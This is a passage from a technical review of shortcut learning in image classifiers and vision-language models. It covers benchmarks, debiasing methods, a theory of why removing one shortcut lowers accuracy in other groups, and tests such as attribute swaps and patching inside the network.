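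On Multi-Color MNIST, the proposed method averages 80.0% and GroupDRO 78.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods had labels for both colours, but they score only 48.1% and 52.3% in CC. DebiAN, which Li, Hoogs and Xu introduced with this dataset, averages 72.0%. That is much better or slightly worse than ERM, depending on which of the two published ERM results is the baseline.

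### ImageNet: three cues, tested one at a time

In a 2023 study, Li, Evtimov and colleagues looked for the same trade-offs on ImageNet, using the altered test images described earlier. They retrained only the last layer of a trained ResNet50 with each method. Three of the methods edit a single cue in the training images. In the table, a gap closer to zero is better. The carton gap is the rise in accuracy on cartons when a watermark is present.

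| Training | Original accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark edits | 76.3 | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture edits | 75.9 | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background edits | 76.0 | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| EIIL | 71.6 | −33.5 | +24 | −66.0 | −6.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

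Each kind of edit narrows the gap for its own cue. The researchers conclude that such methods amplify other shortcuts, but the losses from single-cue edits are small. The largest is a rise in the carton gap from 30 to 36 points, which amounts to three images because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons. The others are about half a point or less. EIIL is a clearer case of amplification, with a watermark gap eight points wider than ERM's. Last Layer Ensemble narrows all five gaps that the study measured, including one for texture on drawings and sculptures.

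Large pretrained models also gave mixed results. SWAG, which first learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images, had a background gap of −10.4 points when the researchers retrained only its last layer on ImageNet and −4.4 when they retrained the whole network. An ordinary model with the same network structure had a gap of −5.4, so SWAG did worse or better than ordinary training depending on how the researchers adapted it.

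Two tests meant to measure reliance on texture can also give opposite results. SWAG with a retrained last layer has a wider gap than the ordinary model on images with altered textures (−67.3 against −62.6) but a much narrower one on drawings and sculptures (−19.8 against −50.4).

Some of the reported losses are wider gaps in models that became more accurate on both the original and the altered images. A larger SWAG model, with the whole network retrained, has a texture gap of −63.5 points, compared with −61.4 for its ordinary counterpart. But its accuracy on the original images is 88.1%, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary model. Subtracting the gaps gives accuracies on the altered images of 24.6% and 18.3%. The larger model's gap is wider only because it improved more on the originals.

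CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, had gaps no wider than the ordinary model's on any of the five measures. Its carton gap was still +12, perhaps because captioned pictures from the web also include cartons with watermarks.

### Vision-language models

Many current models can answer written questions about images without any training on the benchmark itself. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked such models whether the person in a CelebA photograph had blond hair. Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, answered correctly for 96.6% of the blond men, the group on which ERM classifiers often score below 50%.

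| Hair | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Not blond | 81.7 | 74.8 |

The result shows that a model never trained on CelebA's hair labels can avoid the old failure on blond men, but the model may still use gender. Its accuracy is now lowest on women who are not blond. It labels a quarter of them blond, compared with 18% of men who are not blond. Its accuracy on blond men is high partly because it tends to label people blond in general. Mean accuracy is 90.0% for the two groups that fit the stereotype (blond women and men who are not blond) and 85.7% for the other two, a difference of 4.3 points in the direction of the old shortcut.

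Even this difference is uncertain. Hosseini and colleagues point out that CelebA's hair labels are unreliable, and that when the model disagreed with the label, people often could not tell which was right. The test also covers only one bias attribute, so it cannot show what happens when two, such as gender and age, both conflict with the label.

On Waterbirds, the same model still has a large gap in accuracy between usual and unusual backgrounds. It correctly classifies 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land, and 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% on water. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy is 22.6 points lower on the unusual background. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the pasted images may confuse such models for other reasons.

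Their main experiment used ordinary photographs. For each kind of object, a language model suggested things that often appear near it, and a detection program found the photographs with the most and the least of each. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Qwen2-VL recognized objects in 95.3% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 80.1% of those without it. The figures for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, were 96.9% and 86.4%. The researchers picked the cue with the largest gap for each object and model, so the gap for a typical cue would be smaller. The photographs without the cue may also show the object less clearly.

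*SpuriVerse* is harder still. It consists of images on which such models had made errors attributable to spurious correlations, and the best model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9%. Because the images were chosen for their difficulty, this score doesn't measure how common these errors are.

The largest test with two attributes is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), which covers 194 models that match pictures with short descriptions. On UrbanCars, three models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ enormously:

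| Model | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, SO400M | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| SigLIP2, gopt | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIP, bigG | 83.0 | 31.2 |

Larger models tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). Size correlates less with worst-group accuracy, at 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. When only model size changed, the larger model did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The amount of training data correlated more strongly, at 0.41.

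The study also divides the UrbanCars images by whether the background and the object each conflict with the type of car. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when neither conflicts, 0.49 when only the background does, 0.25 when only the object does and 0.16 when both do. A misleading object therefore weakens the correlation more than a misleading background, and it is weakest when both mislead. These correlations are calculated across models, so they do not measure any one model's accuracy in the four groups.

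A low worst-group score is also harder to interpret here than for a classifier trained on UrbanCars. These models classify cars by matching images to descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car". A model that matches most cars to the urban descriptions will do badly on every group of country cars, even if the background and object don't affect its predictions. Accuracy in the four pooled groups would distinguish this tendency from reliance on a shortcut.

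## Why can removing one shortcut lower accuracy in another group?

On UrbanCars, methods that reduced the harm from an unusual background often lost accuracy on cars with an unusual object, and vice versa. Li, Evtimov and colleagues described this trade-off but left a theory of it to future work. In November 2026, Alavi proposed one that treats the cues in an image as votes of different strengths. Under this theory, a group can lose accuracy even if the model doesn't rely more on the remaining shortcut.

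### Cues as weighted votes

In this model, an image has one core feature, such as the shape of the bird, and any number of shortcuts. The core feature points to the true class, and each shortcut either agrees or conflicts with it. Every cue has a fixed strength, and the classifier is right when the margin is above zero:

margin = core strength + strengths of the shortcuts that agree − strengths of the shortcuts that conflict

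The majority vote among cheekbones, gender and age described earlier is the case in which all the strengths are equal.

To remove a shortcut, a program edits every training image so that the shortcut takes a random value. The shortcut then carries no information about the class, so training gives it no weight in the sum.

In this example, the core feature has strength 3, shortcut A has strength 2 and shortcut B has strength 4. The table gives the margin in each group, and the first letter of each group's name refers to shortcut A.

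| Group | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| GC (only B conflicts) | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| CG (only A conflicts) | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| CC | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In GC, the core feature is weaker than B, so the classifier is correct only when A adds to the core feature. Once training removes A, the margin drops from 1 to −1 and the classifier is wrong, although B's strength is still 4. In CC, removing A raises the margin from −3 to −1, but the classifier is still wrong.

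In general, removing a shortcut of strength s lowers the margin by s in groups where the shortcut agreed with the class, and raises it by s in groups where it conflicted. A group where it agreed therefore changes from right to wrong exactly when its margin was above zero and no greater than s. GC had a margin of 1 and A has a strength of 2, so removing A changes GC from right to wrong.

Removing a shortcut can't lower worst-group accuracy in this way. The lowest margin is always in the group where every remaining shortcut conflicts with the label, and it equals the core strength minus the strengths of those shortcuts. Removing one means subtracting less, so the lowest margin rises.

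The Unbiased average has no such guarantee. Removing A reduces the number of groups the classifier gets right from three of the four to two, so the average falls from 75% to 50%. Worst-group accuracy is 0% both before and after.

Removing B instead would have let the classifier get all four groups right. It gets every group right once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined, and removing the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest steps. As Alavi notes, Zheng and Makar had already shown in *Causally Motivated Multi-shortcut Identification and Removal* (2022) that it is enough to remove some set of shortcuts, not necessarily all of them.

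### Where the strengths come from

The additive rule follows from two standard descriptions of how a simple classifier learns. The first is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that a cue points to the right class in 95% of the training images. Seeing the cue makes that class 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely as the other. If the cues are independent within each class, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns exactly this sum, and the strength of a cue is

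s = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of training images in which the cue points to the right class. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, and one that is right 90% of the time has 2.20. A randomized shortcut is right half the time, which gives a strength of zero. The other cues keep their strengths, because each depends only on its own p.

In one simulation, the core feature indicated the correct label 80% of the time, and three shortcuts did so 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. In the group where only the second shortcut indicated the wrong label, removing the first shortcut lowered the margin for the correct label from 2.74 to −0.20. As predicted, the fitted classifier went from right to wrong on that group in all ten runs.

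The second description covers noise-free data, in which the core feature and all the remaining shortcuts indicate the correct label in every training image. Many different weightings then classify the training set perfectly. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks, slowly approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

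Since these cues always agree in training, the max-margin solution gives a cue of size b in the input a weight proportional to b. The cue therefore contributes an amount proportional to b², which is its strength. A removed shortcut gets no weight, because its random values would lower the margin on some training images. The classifier still uses the remaining shortcuts, even though the core feature alone would be enough.

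### Cats, dogs and four shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on the four-shortcut CIFAR-10 set by training networks for all 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to remove, with five runs of each. This gave 512 combinations of a starting set of removals, one further removal and a group. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly removed shortcut had agreed with the class and another shortcut still conflicted with it.

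When training had already removed every shortcut that conflicts in a group, removing one that agrees lowered the group's accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The predicted change was zero. Most of the loss came from removing the last shortcut, which lowered these groups' accuracy by 24.5 points.

Accuracy falls because the core feature is unreliable in such small pictures. The network had been using the shortcuts to correctly classify cats and dogs that it could not otherwise tell apart. The 97.6% figure does not reflect this failure because it counts any fall in accuracy as a success if the removed shortcut agreed with the class, including about 45 falls in groups where the rule predicts no change.

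Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% to 70.9% when training removed all four shortcuts, but almost all the gain came with the last removal. With three shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy averaged only 6.3%, because any one remaining shortcut is a stronger cue than the animal. Removing one more shortcut significantly lowered it in two of the 32 possible cases, by less than one point each time and from a level close to zero. The worst group's margin rose in all 32.

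The Unbiased average for this dataset, which is the mean accuracy over the 16 groups, also changed little when only some of the shortcuts were removed. It was 51.1% with ordinary training, between 50.0% and 55.8% for every partial set of removals, and 72.4% with all four removed. Removing the grating in addition to the tint and border lowered it from 54.4% to 50.0%, and the network then classified images by the one remaining shortcut, the corner patch.

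In a larger version with eight shortcuts, protection against some did not carry over to others. After training removed the first four shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points across the 15 groups where only the other four conflicted. Eleven of these groups lost accuracy significantly and none gained.

### Birds, backgrounds and watermarks

Waterbirds-2S is a more favourable test because the network is pretrained on ImageNet and recognizes birds well. The table shows accuracy by group, where the first letter of each label stands for the background and the second for the watermark. Three figures in the second row are calculated from published changes.

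| Removed in training | GG | GC | CG | CC | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 88.8 |
| Background | 99.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 96.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.7 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

Removing the background lowers accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark conflicts. Removing the watermark lowers it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background does. Worst-group accuracy, taken over these four groups, rises from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second. (The 93.4% is the average of each run's lowest score, so it can be slightly below every group's average.)

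Unlike MultiCelebA's groups, these groups pool the classes without giving them equal weight. Since 79% of the birds are landbirds, a classifier that called every bird a landbird would score 78.9% in each group, which is higher than the ordinary network's 66.5% in CC.

Averaged over both kinds of background, a conflicting watermark lowers accuracy by about 14 points before the background is removed and by 6 after, because the watermark no longer combines with a misleading background in CC. With a usual background, the drop grows from 2.3 points to 5.8, so the loss in GC alone could suggest that the watermark matters more after the removal.

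### What the idealized model leaves out

In the theory, every image in a group has the same margin, so the group's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, but real images have different margins. On average, the bird in Waterbirds-2S contributes about 4.7 to the network's score and the two shortcuts together contribute about 3.5, so the rule applied to these averages predicts no errors in any group. The observed losses come from birds that are harder to recognize than average. A version of the rule that uses each image's own margin predicted better, and on the CIFAR-10 set its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones.

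The theory also assumes that the program edits every training image. When Alavi's simulations left half of them unedited, the model still gave some weight to the removed shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. On the bird photographs, by contrast, editing half the images gave almost the same results as editing all of them.

Faulty edits are more serious. In one experiment, 5% of the edits replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. With only the background removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% reached with ordinary training. The guarantee that worst-group accuracy never falls therefore holds only if the edits leave the core feature intact.

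The linear model's features are fixed, whereas a network has to learn its own. On the CIFAR-10 set, retraining only the last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The features learned in ordinary training contained very little information about the animals for the last layer to use.

The theory covers training on edited images, but GroupDRO and JTT reweight existing images. The rule could plausibly explain their trade-offs on UrbanCars, but it has not been derived for these two methods.

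### Shortcuts learned at different times

Li, Evtimov and colleagues offer an explanation for methods without attribute labels, based on the order in which a model learns the shortcuts. LfF, JTT and EIIL use another model's behaviour to infer which images conflict with the shortcuts, and this works well only if that model is relying on all the shortcuts at the time.

To check, the researchers ran an ERM model on UrbanCars validation images in which car type, background and object are unrelated, and measured how often its predictions matched each of the three labels. After one pass through the training data, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

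A model that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on cars with an unusual background. JTT gives those images extra weight, which reduces the final model's reliance on the background but has much less effect on its reliance on the object. This fits the wider object gaps that JTT and EIIL produced when the early model was trained for one pass over the data.

Learning order explains the two-pass results less well. After two passes, the early model follows both cues about equally, so its mistakes should reveal both, yet the background gap widened and the object gap narrowed. Learning order also explains only which shortcut a method misses, not why accuracy in the corresponding group falls below that of ERM. Under the additive rule, accuracy falls because the shortcut that the method suppressed had been helping in that group.

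### Losses that pull in opposite directions

Kim and colleagues describe the same tension during training. Their picture shows what happens to the loss in each group when a small change to the model moves it towards one of the cues. For MultiCelebA, with gender as the first letter and age as the second, it looks like this:

| Change towards | GG | GC | CG | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender shortcut | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
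| Age shortcut | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Cheekbones | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Relying less on the gender shortcut reverses the first row, so the loss rises in GG and GC. GC contains the faces whose gender had been helping and whose age conflicts, which is the group that Alavi's rule predicts will do worse.

The picture illustrates the idea behind Kim and colleagues' training method, and it relies on the core feature working for every group. They argue that a model that fits all groups perfectly exists in principle, because the task is the same in every group. In the cat and dog images, the core feature was too weak for that, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99.2% to 73.0% when all four shortcuts were removed.

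### Does the other shortcut become stronger?

The UrbanCars paper claims in its title that mitigating one shortcut "amplifies others", and its tables mark any gap wider than ERM's as increased reliance. Kim and colleagues similarly write that mitigating one bias often promotes another. According to Alavi, the gap can widen just because the model has lost a helpful cue. The two explanations call for different remedies, because only amplification implies that the debiasing method itself has made the remaining shortcut more influential.

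Earlier theory shows that a real increase is possible. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Their example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s₁ = s₂ = 1 and the target is 2.

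Many weightings fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. It gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. Without s₂, z₁ and s₁ get a weight of 1 each. A one-unit change in s₁ now moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3, so the model is more sensitive to the remaining spurious feature.

Substituting the definitions of s₁ and s₂ shows who gains and who loses:

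with both: 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃

without s₂: 2z₁ − 3z₂

The true weights on z₂ and z₃ are both 2. The error in the z₂ weight grows from 4 to 5 and the error in the z₃ weight shrinks from 4 to 2, so predictions get worse for groups that differ mainly in z₂ and better for groups that differ mainly in z₃.

Khani and Liang also trained small networks to predict whether celebrities wear lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as additional inputs. Removing hair colour made the networks slightly more sensitive to earrings. Setting each person's earrings label to the value that hurt accuracy most caused a loss of 16.8 points without hair colour, compared with 15.4 points with it. Accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3% when hair colour was removed. The effect is small, and the paper labels the features inconsistently in this experiment.

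In the regression example, the weight on z₁ rose by the same factor as the weight on s₁. This matters in regression because larger weights produce larger changes in the predicted number. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of the margin, so multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change its decisions.

The max-margin model has the same property. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature has size 1 and the shortcuts have sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Removing the first shortcut raises the weight of the second, relative to the overall size of the weights, from 0.467 to 0.548. The weights of the third shortcut and the core feature rise by the same 17%. The model still goes from right to wrong on the group in which the second and third shortcuts conflict, entirely because the first shortcut no longer supports the correct answer. So saying that a classifier relies more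 on a shortcut has to mean that the shortcut has become stronger relative to the core feature.

Alavi measured a cue's strength in trained networks by changing that cue in an image and recording how much the network's score changed. The table compares these measurements on Waterbirds-2S with accuracy in the group where only the remaining shortcut conflicts with the label.

| Network | Removed | Score change from the other shortcut | Accuracy where only the other conflicts |
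|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Background | 2.6 → 3.3 | 97.3 → 93.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Watermark | 4.4 → 5.0 | 91.9 → 86.2 |
| CLIP, whole network retrained | Background | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4 → 94.8 |
| CLIP, whole network retrained | Watermark | 2.6 → 4.1 | 96.2 → 90.1 |
| CLIP, last layer retrained | Background | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2 → 89.5 |
| CLIP, last layer retrained | Watermark | 5.5 → 5.6 | 94.5 → 84.2 |

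The loss of a cue better explains the last two rows. Accuracy drops by 7 and 10 points, although the remaining shortcut affects the score less than before in one case and about as much in the other. The remaining shortcut's effect rises in the first four rows, but these rises are harder to interpret because the scale of the scores varies between training runs. When training removed the watermark shortcut from ResNet-50, the background's effect on the score grew by 14%, but the bird's effect grew by about 20%, from 9.3 to 11.2. The background's effect therefore became slightly weaker relative to the bird's.

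The CIFAR-10 results are mostly similar. Removing each of the four shortcuts in turn and measuring the other three gives twelve comparisons with ordinary training. The average effect of the remaining shortcut on the score fell in nine of them. All three increases were for the grating, which one of the five ordinary networks had hardly used. In that run, the network began to rely on the grating after training had removed the other three shortcuts, and the average score change from randomizing the grating rose from 0.08 to 2.97.

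Research on "gradient starvation" suggests why this can happen. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one, even if the rarer one identifies the class perfectly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network can reduce its loss using some of the useful features and fail to learn the rest. If training removes the features the network learned first, the loss stays high, which can drive the network to learn others, including other shortcuts. This could explain why the remaining shortcut's effect rose clearly when Alavi retrained all of CLIP but not when training changed only the last layer, though the varying scale of the scores makes this uncertain.

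Published group accuracies are sometimes enough to tell the two readings apart. On UrbanCars, GC and CC differ only in the background, so by the additive rule their margins differ by twice the background's strength. CutMix raised accuracy in GC from 86.4% to 91.8% and lowered it in CC from 28.4% to 10.1%. One margin rose while the other fell, so the background must have become stronger, which means CutMix did amplify that shortcut. GroupDRO trained on background labels lowered accuracy in both GG and GC and raised it in both CG and CC. Each of these pairs differs only in the object, and accuracy moved in the same direction within each pair, so the accuracies do not show whether the object became stronger or the model only relied less on the background.

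## Does low accuracy in a conflicting group prove that the model uses the attribute?

The groups usually contain different pictures, so a gap in accuracy between two groups shows only that the attribute correlates with the model's errors. Something other than the attribute may cause those errors.

### Other causes of a low score

The images in a conflicting group may be harder to classify. If the blond men in a collection happen to appear in darker photographs, even a classifier that ignores gender will make more mistakes on them.

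The labels may be worse. Suppose that a random share e of a group's labels is wrong and that the classifier's true accuracy in a two-class task is a. The measured accuracy is then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If a classifier's true accuracy is 95% and one label in ten is wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%, nine points lower solely because of the label errors.

An unlabelled attribute may correlate with the labelled one, as hair length does with gender. The group may also be so rare in the training data that the network never learned the features needed to recognize its images.

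Accuracy well below 50% rules out some explanations for a low score. In a two-class task where each group gives both classes equal weight, a classifier that learned nothing useful about a group would score about 50% on it. Random label errors cannot push a good classifier below that level unless they affect more than half of the images. In Alavi's comparison, ERM scored 37.1% in the CC group of UrbanCars, so something in those images must point to the wrong class. The same model scored about 90% in CG and 88% in GC, where harder images or bad labels could explain the whole loss. This reasoning does not apply to class-by-attribute groups, where a preference for the other class can by itself reduce accuracy to zero.

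### Controls for the other causes

A developer can control for hard images and bad labels by training a second model of the same design on data in which the attribute does not predict the class, then testing both models on the same images. If accuracy is 30 points lower in the conflicting group than in the guiding group for the original model, but only 10 points lower for the second, the images or their labels could account for 10 points of the original model's drop. The other 20 depend on the training data.

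Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use a balanced model in a similar way, but they compare which image regions are important to the models instead of how accurate the models are. They train three models: the one under test, one on attribute-balanced data, and one that predicts the attribute. They divide each test image into regions, rank the regions by their importance to each model, and check whether the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's. Their tests cover hair colour and gender in CelebA, as well as chest X-rays and brain scans with the patient's sex as the attribute. The method can locate a shortcut that people cannot see, although Achara and colleagues describe its evidence as correlational too.

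Balancing the data by gender also weakens the link between the class and whatever accompanies gender, such as hair length. If a gap disappears after balancing, the developer therefore still can't tell which of these features the model used. To find out, the developer has to compare images that match on the accompanying attribute. For example, in the CelebA audit described earlier, people with beards seemed to lose 59 points, but among men alone the estimated loss was about 16. Such matching works only for labelled attributes.

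A balanced training set often contains more images of the rare group, so testing whether rarity explains the low accuracy requires a different control. One solution is to keep the rare images and discard the surplus common ones, as SUBG does. On UrbanCars, SUBG with labels for both attributes trained on all 20 CC images and only 60 others, and scored 64.8% in CC. ERM trained on the same 20 images plus 7,980 others and scored 28.4%. The small number of CC images therefore cannot explain ERM's score. Adding thousands of images in which background and object agreed with the class lowered accuracy in CC.

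Retraining only the last layer, on images with randomized shortcuts, can show whether the network had learned the necessary features. On Waterbirds-2S, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% that Alavi reached by retraining the whole network. The ERM network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the shortcuts too much weight. Retraining the last layer helped much less on the four-shortcut cat and dog images, where ERM's features for the animals were also poor.

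Another control is to test the model on images without the object. Hosseini and colleagues asked Llama-3.2, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, whether a picture contained a fire hydrant. It recognized 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses, but the hydrants in warehouses could have been harder to see. That can't explain why the model also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random images without one.

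### Changing one attribute and nothing else

An attribute swap tests the attribute directly. The developer takes a test image, replaces only the background or only the object, and runs the model on both versions. The swap rate is the share of images for which the answer changes:

swap rate = images with a changed answer / images tested

Each image serves as its own control, so a difference in difficulty between groups cannot produce the result. The calculation does not use the class labels, so labeling errors do not affect the result either.

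The table shows the swap rates that Alavi measured on UrbanCars beside the gaps from the same experiment.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Background swap rate (%) | Object swap rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −8.3 | −10.1 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| JTT | −1.2 | −16.4 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | −6.8 | −4.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| DFR, both labels | −4.8 | −3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
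| PEEL | −0.5 | −2.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

ERM's swap rates understate how much it relies on the background. Alavi defines a swap as drawing the new value at random, so about half of the new backgrounds are of the same type as the old one. Even a classifier that used only the type of background would therefore have a swap rate of about 50%.

PEEL's swap rates are close to zero, but it was trained on the same kind of swaps, so the low rates mainly show that the training achieved its aim. A classifier that called every car urban would also have a swap rate of zero, but PEEL's 97.8% accuracy in CC is separate evidence that it still recognizes the cars.

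The group accuracies help explain why ERM has the larger gap for the object but the higher swap rate for the background. Averaged over both kinds of object, ERM is 30.4 points less accurate with an unusual background than with a usual one. If half of the swaps switch between a usual and an unusual background, this difference requires them to change at least 15.2% of the answers. The corresponding minimum for the object is 16.1%. The observed rate for the object, 18.0%, is close to its minimum, while the rate for the background is almost eight points above its minimum. The additional changed answers either cancel out in the averages or come from details of the particular scene. A new background also alters far more of the picture than a new object does.

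JTT is a more extreme case. Its accuracy differs by only about one point between usual and unusual backgrounds, yet 14.6% of its answers change when the background does. So nearly as many answers must change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. JTT may respond to details of the scene without consistently favouring one type, or many of its answers may be so uncertain that any large edit would change them.

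The same thing happens with DFR on Waterbirds. Background swaps change 8.4% of DFR's answers, compared with 13.1% for ERM and 1.5% for PEEL, even though DFR's four group accuracies, all between 92.2% and 94.2%, suggest that it hardly depends on the background. Group accuracy measures whether a type of background helps or hurts on balance, while the swap rate counts every answer that depends on the background shown.

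### Checking the swap

A high swap rate can come from the editing itself. A placebo swap controls for this by replacing a background with another of the same type, or a cow with another country object. Only the effect of changing the type beyond that of the placebo swap is evidence of the shortcut.

Alavi tested an automatic search for shortcuts that first compared each edit with small changes in brightness and blur. By this standard, 10 of 30 placebo swaps counted as shortcuts, as did 9 of 28 edits on models that training had already made robust to them. This happened partly because the search used images on which the model was unusually confident or unsure, and almost any large edit shifts the score on such images. When Alavi compared edits with placebo swaps instead, both counts fell to zero, and the search still found the same shortcuts in its first round.

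A low swap rate can mean that the edits failed. When an image generator made the edits in the same project, it rarely damaged the bird or car, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check actually changed the type of background. If 30% of edits succeed and 6% of answers change, the rate among successful edits could be as high as 20%. A developer has to check both that the attribute changed and that the object did not.

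### When other cues hide the effect

Even perfect swaps can miss a shortcut. Alavi gives an example that uses the additive rule from the previous section, with a core feature of strength 1 and two shortcuts of strength 0.8 each. When all three cues agree, the margin is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

Swapping one shortcut to its opposite value lowers the margin to 1.0 and leaves the answer unchanged, but swapping both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the answer wrong. If a developer tests only images in which all cues agree, as they do in most training images, single swaps change no answers, and the model seems to use neither shortcut.

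Starting from a GC or CG image solves the problem in this example, because one shortcut already conflicts there and a single swap can change the prediction. Swapping both attributes at once also works, but the number of combinations grows quickly as shortcuts are added.

Alavi tested this on the eight-shortcut version of the cat and dog pictures. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, because when one shortcut was changed, the other seven usually kept the answer the same. A test that measured the change in the model's score found all eight, because it can detect a shortcut that weakens an answer without reversing it. PEEL then trained on edits for the eight shortcuts and reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy.

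UrbanCars has only two shortcuts, and both tests detected them. Background swaps moved ERM's score by about 5.0 on average and object swaps by about 4.5, compared with at most 1.8 for harmless edits. A change in score is more sensitive than a swap rate, but a swap rate is easier to interpret because it counts decisions. A shortcut that moves the score without changing any answers does no harm on the images tested, but it may do harm when other cues change.

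### Removing a cue inside the network

Swaps show that a cue in the picture affects the answer, but not where in the network this happens. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, trace the effect through the layers. They start with a pair of images, one with the cue and one without it, and run both through the same network. At one layer, they copy the values for the cue's location from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. They then calculate how much of the cue's effect this removes:

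share removed = (original score − score after copying) / (original score − score without the cue)

If the original score is 8, the score without the cue is 5 and the score after copying is 5.6, the share removed is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. Wang and Lu repeat this separately at every layer.

In early layers, copying removes most of the effect. In later layers, the cue's influence has spread to other parts of the image's internal representation, so replacing the original location no longer removes much of it. On UrbanCars, the share removed fell to 20% or less for at least three layers in a row in 86% of cases with ResNet-50 and 89% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The median starting point of these low stretches was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and replacing a wider area moved it later. The 86% and 89% cover only cases in which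 removing the cue had clearly lowered the score, so they do not measure how often the models used a cue.

A test that deletes a cue late in the network can therefore show little effect even if the cue influenced the answer. The finding also makes an experiment by Hosseini and colleagues harder to interpret. They deleted the parts of a model's image representation that covered an object, and the model often still identified the object. They attribute this to spurious cues, but the remaining parts may have kept traces of the object.

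Wang and Lu also trained a module that, at a layer chosen for each image, fills in a cue's location as if the cue were absent. They used it to remove the background, the object or both. In the table, an effect of 1.00 means the prediction is as far from the cue-free prediction as it was before the removal, and 0 means the two match.

| Removed | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Background effect left | Object effect left | Joint effect left |
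|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background | 68.1 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Object | 65.8 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Both at once | 78.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Background, then object | 80.1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Removing either cue alone leaves more than half of their combined effect. Removing both works best in two steps, probably because a broad background and a small object require different layers.

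Wang and Lu interpret the values 1.05 and 1.04 as a sign that weakening one shortcut can increase the relative contribution of the other. The evidence for this is weak because the increases are barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.03, and their method of measuring the object's effect could produce an increase by itself. The comparison image has no object but keeps its original background, so removing the background's influence can move the prediction away from the one for the comparison image even if the object's influence stays the same.

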